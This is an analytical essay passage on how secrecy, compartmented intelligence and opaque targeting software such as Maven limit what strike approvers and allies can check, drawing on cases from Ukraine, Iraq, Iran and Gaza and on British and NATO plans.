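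Withdrawn reports cause a related problem. In 2002 Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, obtained reports on Iraqi chemical weapons from a new source and later withdrew them. Tony Blair, the prime minister, and his defence secretary learned of the withdrawal only through an official review in 2004, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the war. If such news took that long to reach a prime minister, it might never reach an approver whose only link to the report is a score. Even if it did, someone would have to recalculate the score without the report.

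### Harmless items that become secret together

An explanation can be secret even if none of its inputs is. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a paper from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, gives the example of a satellite image of a field. The image alone may need no protection, but adding the date, the place and the satellite's orbit can make it highly classified, because together they show what the satellite can see and when.

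This is called classification by compilation. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the US classification system, sets out the binding rule for American agencies in *Classified National Security Information* (2010). If combining unclassified items reveals something new that meets the criteria for secrecy, staff must refer the combination to an official with the authority to classify it.

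An analyst who compiles one file a week can follow this rule, but software might make thousands of combinations a day, far more than any official could consider. Chris Mouton, an engineer at the research institute RAND, told MIT Technology Review that nobody had yet come up with great answers on how to classify the products of such systems (*Phase two of military AI has arrived*, 2025). ISOO has since issued a notice on using classified and other controlled information with AI, *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026), so the question may now be less open.

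Marking everything secret would be the easiest way to handle the volume of nominations. It would protect sources, but the Mack Institute notes that overclassification slows decisions on sharing intelligence with allies. It would also weaken the American policy of building coalition target folders from releasable sources. Suppose software picked out the workshop using only commercial satellite images, a business register and public posts. Any ally could read each item, but the full list would show which buildings the coalition watches and what it looks for, so officials might withhold it.

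An approver who suspects that withheld evidence is overclassified has little recourse. ISOO's rule lets "authorized holders" of classified information challenge its status, including holders outside the agency that classified it, but a holder must already have access. An approver without access would have to persuade a holder to make the challenge.

### Error rates that an ally cannot check

A good test record could make up for much of the missing explanation. Convery (2021) points out in *Ensuring Decision Advantage on the Future Battlefield* that people rely on satellite navigation without following its calculations because it works every day. Convery, who wrote the paper for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, wants analysts and operators to compare software's results with their own in peacetime until they no longer need to question it so often.

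The comparison with navigation is imperfect because an approver may never learn what was inside a building, whereas drivers soon find out whether they have arrived at the right place. Convery doesn't discuss allies, but an ally left out of the peacetime comparisons would presumably be told that the software works without seeing the evidence for itself.

Even accurate figures from the supplier's own tests may mislead an ally whose sector has a different share of real targets. Suppose the software flags 90% of real rocket workshops and 10% of harmless buildings. If one in five candidate buildings is a rocket workshop, 69% of the flagged buildings will be real targets. If only one in fifty is, the figure drops to 16%.

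An ally that knows the two rates can make this correction itself, but not if the rates change without its knowledge. For example, if bakeries in its sector get fuel deliveries at night, the software might flag 25% of harmless buildings there. With one real workshop in every five candidates, only 47% of the flagged buildings would then be workshops, but the ally would still expect 69%.

The ally could discover this without reading any secret reports. It could submit a few hundred buildings whose use it already knows and ask for their scores. If the software wrongly flags 10% of harmless buildings, a test on 200 of them would usually measure that rate to within about four percentage points. The supplier might refuse because the scores would show where its sources are good. The ally would also have to reveal which buildings it knows about. Still, it seems reasonable for the ally to request this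 test before its officers rely on the software.

American commanders may have a milder version of the same problem. Private companies own much of the software, including Palantir's Maven system. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that this makes it hard for the military to inspect targeting algorithms for hidden biases that lead them to misidentify civilians. In that case, commercial secrecy keeps the test data from the approver, whatever the approver's security clearance.

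### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, calls the combination of secrecy and opaque software a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she writes that Congress and the courts already struggle to check classified decisions. She argues that the opacity of AI makes it even harder for outsiders to check the government and prevents officials from fully understanding their own decisions.

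Deeks developed the argument in a book, and Patel (2025) identifies some of its practical consequences in a review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that intelligence officials used AI to produce an important report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

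The argument is mainly about oversight, but it applies fairly well to the approver. An approver with access to every compartment still could not see how the software produces its nominations, and if the software were changed to provide explanations, the approver might not be allowed to read them. A government that attempts only one of these reforms may gain much less than it expects.

The metaphor overstates the importance of the software's opacity, though. To correct 86% to 50%, the approver only needs to know that the score was based on the ally's report, and a list of inputs would show that even if nobody understood the calculation. Measuring error rates doesn't require understanding the calculation either. If an analyst produced the score by adding up points on a paper checklist, and the list of inputs was secret, the approver would be equally unable to make the correction. Opacity matters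 more when evidence conflicts, for instance if the software had all the pictures of bread vans and still gave the workshop 0.91.

Human judgement is opaque too, but people can answer questions about it. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir says users of its MetaConstellation platform can also ask for clarification of its outputs in plain language. These answers would help only if they described how the software actually produced the output, and they would carry the same security markings as any other output.

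Deeks hopes that allies can act as a check, since they have some view of American tools and the United States needs their cooperation. A red card holder could, for example, refuse to commit aircraft until the supplier shares its test results. This would work best for a country whose aircraft the coalition can't easily replace. A small contributor that depends on American intelligence would have much less leverage.

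Patel doubts some of Deeks's other remedies. She argues that rules requiring the government to notify Congress assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas battlefield software may run continuously. This is less of a problem for strikes because each nomination is a separate event. Staff could log the inputs to each one, even if nobody outside the compartments could read the log until an investigation.

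### Software with access to every compartment

Software might also reduce the harm that secrecy does. A program cleared for every compartment could compare reports that no single officer may read in full, and pass on only a warning. In the workshop case, it could find that the score and the ally's report have the same origin. The approver would read "Two items in this package depend on one source" and lower the estimate from 86% towards 50%, without anyone else learning anything about the informant.

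The MI6 reports on Iraq show why such a check could be valuable. To protect its new source, MI6 withheld a report on chemical weapons production from the experts in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, another part of the British inquiry's report, quotes the 2004 review's conclusions. The review found that the government's public dossier made a stronger claim about chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified, and that MI6 lost expertise that would have helped it judge the source. It saw no evidence of an "insuperable obstacle" to showing the experts the report, which it said "must now be treated as unsafe".

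The review's remedy in that case was to let a few more people read the report, which doesn't require software. But a handful of experts can't compare every secret report with every target when a campaign strikes hundreds in a day.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 out of 100 nominations are wrong and that compartmented evidence contradicts each of them. If the program catches 8 of these and raises false alarms about 9 of the other 90, it issues 17 warnings, about half of them justified. A fully cleared reviewer could then read 17 files instead of 100. Of the 83 nominations without a warning, 2 would be wrong, so the error rate among them would be about 2.4%, compared with 10% for all nominations. The benefit depends on how well the program detects conflicts.

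The approver can't verify the warning any more than the score, but a warning needs less support than a nomination, because a false warning usually delays a strike while a false nomination can get people killed. Delay can also do harm if the workshop does make rockets. The best way to address this problem is through the reviewer, who can read the conflicting reports and tell the approver how serious the conflict is. Staff could also measure the program's reliability by planting known conflicts in test files.

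A more serious objection is that the warning may itself reveal a source. If only one ally has informants in the town, a reader who sees "A report contradicts this nomination" can infer that one of them has probably said something about the workshop. Repeated questions are a greater risk. If the program gave yes-or-no answers about any list of buildings, ten questions could find the one building with a hidden source among 1,024. A program that writes its warnings freely could reveal still more, because a model can base its answers on secret material without reciting it, as the Mack Institute points out.

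These leaks seem manageable for planned strikes. The program could use a few fixed phrases and respond only to real nominations, and the most sensitive warnings could go to the reviewer alone. But under the ordinary marking rules, even a fixed phrase carries the restrictions of the reports it is based on, so officials would have to approve the phrases for release in advance. Every ally whose reports the program compares would also have to agree. An ally might accept a check for shared origins more readily than one for contradictions, because finding a shared origin reveals nothing about what its informants say.

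The program would also gather in one place the secrets that compartments exist to keep apart, so a spy or intruder with access to it could do more damage than one inside any single compartment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could corrupt a system's training data or feed it misleading inputs, and the checking program could fail in this way too. Its owners would have to protect it better than most of the systems it checks.

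The absence of a warning from the program also would not mean that the evidence is independent. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) describes a method for robots that counts evidence according to supplied records of where it came from, and says the method does not certify independence. The same limit would apply to targets. If two informants had heard the story from the same cousin, and neither handler had written this down, the program would find no connection between their reports. Approvers might still take the absence of a warning as approval, especially after months of correct warnings. A message such as "No shared source recorded; two reports have no record of origin" would be safer than a blank space or a green tick.

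## Machine-assisted targeting in use: what passes between allies and classification levels

In Ukraine, American officers gave Ukrainian commanders coordinates and a priority level without the evidence behind them. It is much less clear how many of those coordinates came from software. An official said software had helped to find the targets of the American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, but the military later said it could not tell whether software had helped to find the target of a strike that killed a student.

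The evidence on both comes mainly from officials' public claims and from people who spoke to journalists, some anonymously. These sources can describe a system's purpose or speed quite well, but they are a poor guide to what an officer saw on the screen before approving a particular strike.

### What Maven does and who has it

Maven is the name of both a Pentagon project and a Palantir product. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency later adopted, uses computer vision to find objects in satellite images, video and radar. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is a broader platform that can combine Project Maven's detections with other data, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). Saying that a strike "used Maven" could therefore mean that an algorithm detected the target, or only that staff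 handled the target's file in Palantir's software.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what systems of this type do. They organise data of every kind, from intelligence reports and radar tracks to social media and military chat, into one store of knowledge. They generate information suited to each user's job, let users build their own displays, and automate some of the steps that follow a decision. They also share the store with other users and connect directly to older systems.

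On a typical display, a corps artillery officer might see likely threats, their order of priority and the units best placed to attack them. The officer can use this to choose between target nominations, but not to judge whether one is mistaken. The display may not show whether the officer can open the underlying reports.

Evidence can also be missing because nobody put it into the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two possible new uses, resupplying artillery and planning air missions, and found that the main obstacle was access to data rather than writing the programs. Much of the data was in slides and spreadsheets that individual units kept in their own formats. If the same is true of targeting, an officer with every clearance could still miss a warning that someone had typed into a local spreadsheet.

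The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that went rather badly. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting, and 20 people were doing work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison doesn't show whether the 20 catch as many mistakes as the 2,000 did. An official reported 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences.

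Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people divided the reviews among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This claim about capacity doesn't establish that any team has worked at that rate in a real campaign.

RUSI also lists NATO as a user of the Maven Smart System, but does not say what data NATO's version contains. Under originator control, a NATO officer and an American officer could use identical programs but see very different evidence. The version that the United States gave Ukraine seems to have left out some of the evidence available to Americans.

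### Coordinates without explanations in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the United States set up Task Force Dragon at its Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. According to The New York Times's summary of its investigation, carried by Deccan Herald, American and Ukrainian officers met each morning to set targeting priorities. American and allied intelligence officers then looked for Russian positions in satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications.

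The Ukrainians received much less detail. According to The New York Times (2025), they saw only chains of coordinates on a secure cloud, sorted into "Priority 1", "Priority 2" and so on. The Americans did not say how they had found a position, to keep Russian spies from learning about their sources and methods. The Ukrainian commanders who decided whether to approve a strike therefore had a location and a priority but no description of the source.

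Some officers wanted to call these locations "targets". Others preferred "intel tippers", because the Russians often moved and someone would need to verify the information on the ground. US European Command's intelligence chief, Major General Timothy Brown, chose "points of interest", which one official said let officers truthfully deny having passed on a target. The term was useful diplomatically but, unlike "intel tippers", did not indicate that the information needed checking.

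The reminder mattered because intelligence took time to arrive. In March 2022 the Americans were sharing it within 30 minutes to an hour of receiving it, according to the US Army War College monograph *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026). A vehicle driving at 20 kilometres an hour could be 10 to 20 kilometres away by then. If the later lists really contained only coordinates and priorities, a commander could not tell from them which coordinates were likely to be out of date.

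The Ukrainian general Mykhailo Zabrodskyi remembered asking why his side should trust the intelligence. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, the American commander, told him not to worry about how the Americans had obtained it. The Ukrainians should fire, see whether they liked the results, and report back if they didn't. Donahue was asking them to judge the intelligence by its results, without seeing the evidence behind it.

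This is a reasonable offer when the results are visible, and a Ukrainian drone crew can often see whether a rocket has hit a command post or an empty field. But it takes many successes to rule out a modest error rate. If 30 independent strikes all find a real target, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. A record built on Russian units in the field would also be weak evidence about a building in a town, such as the workshop in the invented case.

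Sharing only coordinates was probably less dangerous in Ukraine than it would be in a counterinsurgency, because many of the targets were army headquarters, launchers and ships. American rules don't require agencies to vet equipment that plainly belongs to an enemy's armed forces. Ukrainian drone operators could sometimes confirm such a target without knowing what first drew attention to it, but it would be harder to confirm by drone that a two-storey workshop assembles rockets.

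American policy, rather than a lack of intelligence, also left gaps in the lists. The Biden administration wanted to avoid direct conflict with Russia, and it changed what it would share as the war went on.

| When | What the United States would share or support |
|---|---|
| Before April 2022 | No targeting data for offensives to retake the Donbas or Crimea |
| From April 2022 | Intelligence for attacks on Russian forces in the Donbas and Crimea, but not in Russia |
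| By October 2022 | Locations of Russian warships just beyond Crimea's territorial waters |
| From May 2024 | Support for strikes within a zone along Russia's northern border with Ukraine |
| Final weeks of the Biden administration | Support for long-range strikes in further parts of Russia |

The White House also barred officers from sharing the whereabouts of Russia's most senior leaders. A Ukrainian commander who saw no point of interest in an area couldn't conclude that no Russians were there, because the Americans might have found some and been forbidden to say so.

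The Americans did not always know what the Ukrainians would do with the information they received. During a routine call in April 2022, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's fleet there. Ukraine sank it soon afterwards. Jones writes that American officials were angry because Ukraine hadn't disclosed its plan and they feared they had enabled the attack. Ukraine also held back detailed operational plans until the summer of 2022, partly because it feared they would expose its limitations and discourage American support. When it shared them, the United States responded with more detailed data on Russian weaknesses. Allies can evidently negotiate for more intelligence, though the data Ukraine received did not necessarily include more about sources.

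These three accounts amount to one source on the details of what Task Force Dragon passed on, because Jones relies on The New York Times for them and the Deccan Herald article comes from the same investigation. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US military aids Ukraine with information, not just weaponry* reported in June 2022 that the United States was taking great care not to reveal how it collected intelligence. That makes the withholding more believable, but it doesn't confirm what the lists looked like.

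### What part Maven played in Ukraine

Donahue's XVIII Airborne Corps, which had spent two years trying out the Maven Smart System, also supplied the headquarters staff in Wiesbaden. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), which carried a New York Times report, the technology at an American intelligence centre in Europe had evolved from Project Maven. The Americans designed the version they gave Ukraine so that it did not rely on their most sensitive intelligence or advanced systems. Airwars calls it a "basic" version, which helped Ukrainian forces identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings.

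If these reports are right, Ukraine received two products, neither of which offered both the best intelligence and a tool it could examine for itself. The coordinates could draw on the most secret American sources because they came with no information about those sources. The software left those sources out, presumably because its users might have been able to work out what it contained.

None of this shows how many points of interest Maven found before a person did. An intelligence officer might have spotted a command post in a satellite image unaided, or reviewed it after the software drew a box around it. The Ukrainian commander would have received the same coordinates either way.

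The difference could have mattered, because the software was worse than people at some tasks. The Kyiv Independent cited Bloomberg's 2024 figures, in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are two years old, and the software may have improved considerably since. They also don't show how often Maven is right when it reports a tank, which is what an approver would most want to know. A program that misses 40% of tanks could still be right nearly every time it reports one, or it could often mistake other vehicles, such as tractors, for tanks.

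### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg later that month that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. Airwars and The Independent describe this as the first such public statement about particular American strikes.

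One strike that night hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The evidence that he was a civilian is fairly good. One source had listed him among a militia's "martyrs", according to Airwars, but most said he belonged to no armed group. In a January 2025 letter, the US military expressed condolences to his family by name.

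When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described.

Both replies could be true, although Airwars considers them contradictory. If the file did not record what the software had contributed, investigators would find no sign of AI in it but could not rule AI out, so the first reply would be much less reassuring than it sounds.

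Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second reply implied the military was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. Her claim goes somewhat further than the reply, which only concerned whether the strike was among the 85. The detections may exist on some system without anyone having matched them to the strike, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff want target folders to preserve all the intelligence used to develop a target, so an investigator should have been able to check.

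The approver might have known more than the file recorded, for example from watching the analysts work. But an approver who relied on the file, like the investigators, could not have told whether software had found the car. That approver would have had no reason to ask about the software's accuracy in desert terrain, where Airwars reports that it can fall below 30%.

Better records might still not have shown that software was to blame. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and the apparent target was the car beside him. Central Command said it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. Maven could have identified the right car, or played no part, and the explosion would still have killed him. To assign blame, an investigator would need to know why the military chose the car and whether anyone checked the street just before the missile arrived.

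The military's usual reviews of civilian harm are unlikely to answer those questions. Airwars, which has read hundreds of them, says they assess whether a strike harmed civilians and have not so far examined the technology used to select the target.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff kept this label when they copied a detection into a target package, the approver would know to ask about the software. The label would not show what data the software had used, and a busy briefer might cut it to fit the material on one slide.

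### The campaign against Iran

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and, according to RUSI, continued at hundreds of strikes a day for five weeks after the first night. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote that AI tools could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

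Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think news reports and Central Command's statements suggest that AI made the pace possible. They had more direct access to the Maven Smart System than to similar systems, but they say classification limited their analysis of systems now in use. The Independent, citing the Washington Post, reports that American forces had paired Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Neither account shows which target nominations came from software or what the approvers could read.

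Cooper's assurance doesn't establish it either, since an officer who reads every intercept and an officer who picks from a list of coordinates both make the final decision. Central Command could say much more about the quality of these decisions without revealing any sources, for instance by publishing how often approvers rejected a nomination or asked for more evidence.

The pace of the strikes is a poor measure of how long approvers spent on each one, because staff can prepare targets years ahead. RUSI describes Israeli systems that "bank" thousands of targets before a war and use AI to keep the records up to date. An approver might have spent an afternoon in 2025 studying a target that was bombed less than a minute after the previous one.

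The main danger with banked targets is that their records go out of date. If a bank holds 3,000 buildings and 1% of them change from military to civilian use each year, about 60 records would be wrong after two years without checks. Software could compare the records with new satellite images far faster than people can, which is a strong argument for using it. But an approver would still need to see when a person or program last checked a building and what that check could have detected, because small signs of civilian use, such as new curtains, are hard to see from space.

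RUSI cites reports that strikes on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. It says that "human error has been blamed" and does not attribute the deaths to AI or secrecy. Human error could mean that an analyst kept a bad record, a planner misread an image or an approver skipped a check. Software might have repeated such an error or failed to catch it, but that is speculation until an investigation establishes what happened.

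RUSI does argue more generally that digital systems appear to enable strikes on this scale, including accidental ones. It also finds it hard to separate the civilian deaths in Iran from the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian protection offices. Those cuts would weaken the checks on any target nomination, whether a person or a machine made it. RUSI concedes that little detailed public data exists on whether the checks in recent campaigns were good enough.

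More direct testimony about an approver's time comes from Gaza. Airwars quotes an anonymous Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a system that at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. The source described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. This is one person's account and may not be typical of Israeli practice. If it is accurate, a higher clearance would have helped the reviewer little, because 20 seconds is not long enough to read the evidence.

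### European approvers and American data

European governments want to find targets much faster, and in a coalition they would probably use some American data to do it. Britain's main project is the Digital Targeting Web, an attempt to bring together earlier digital projects that was announced in May 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal. RUSI quotes plans for commanders to use data from satellites, drones and soldiers that are "both sovereign and allied", so a British approver may receive target nominations based partly on evidence that Britain doesn't own.

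RUSI's evidence comes largely from interviews with British officials, military practitioners and people in industry, along with slides from the Ministry of Defence. Four technology and defence companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the project, though RUSI says it kept its independence. The interviews are good evidence of what the people building these systems want and worry about, but they don't measure how much of Europe's target intelligence is American.

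The paper also does not propose that European countries build up their own target intelligence. Its main advice on coalitions is to align policies, procedures and systems before a war begins. Kaushal's *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, another RUSI paper from 2026, does recommend better European intelligence and surveillance "to reduce reliance on US support", but it does so as part of a case for long-range missiles, not as a way to check the targets an ally nominates.

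RUSI warns that if allied targeting systems are not connected, one country's system may flag a risk to civilians at a site that another's identifies as legitimate to strike. RUSI treats this as a problem of interoperability, but connecting the systems would not get the warning to the other country's approver if it came from a report marked NOFORN.

The planned increase in targets makes such gaps harder to notice. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by JAPCC, a military research centre that supports NATO, says the alliance cannot currently attack hundreds of targets a day. It proposes using AI and cloud computing to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeting staff. RUSI mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. Approving each in five minutes would take 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 officers working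 eight-hour shifts.

RUSI expects that in a war of this intensity, governments would have to let mid-level or even junior commanders approve most strikes. Many of those commanders would probably have access to fewer compartments than the generals and ministers who approve sensitive strikes now. British planners could decide in advance which source descriptions a junior approver must receive.

The team building the Digital Targeting Web seems to be under pressure to speed up targeting. One of its principles, which RUSI quotes from the Ministry's slides, is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI objects that safeguards inherently slow a process down. Applying the principle to secrecy could leave less information in approvers' files, because the quickest way to get a secret report past a disclosure officer is to remove everything except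 the location, as the Americans did for Ukraine.

Many European practitioners doubt that they can accept slower checks. Some told RUSI that their enemies would not feel bound by the same rules, so delay would put their own forces at unacceptable risk. This argument is much stronger for a rocket launcher about to move than for a building that has been on a target list for a year.

A European country could depend less on American intelligence without matching it. Finding one rocket workshop among 10,000 buildings may take satellites, intercepts and informants, but checking a building that an ally has nominated might take one drone and a few mornings. Jones reports that by November 2022 Ukraine had enough intelligence of its own for its commanders to act more independently, while still receiving points of interest from the Americans. A drone could show a British or Dutch approver the bread vans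 without American officials having to release any documents. It would not reveal what an intercepted caller meant by "the workshop", and it would be little use against a target that will be gone within the hour.
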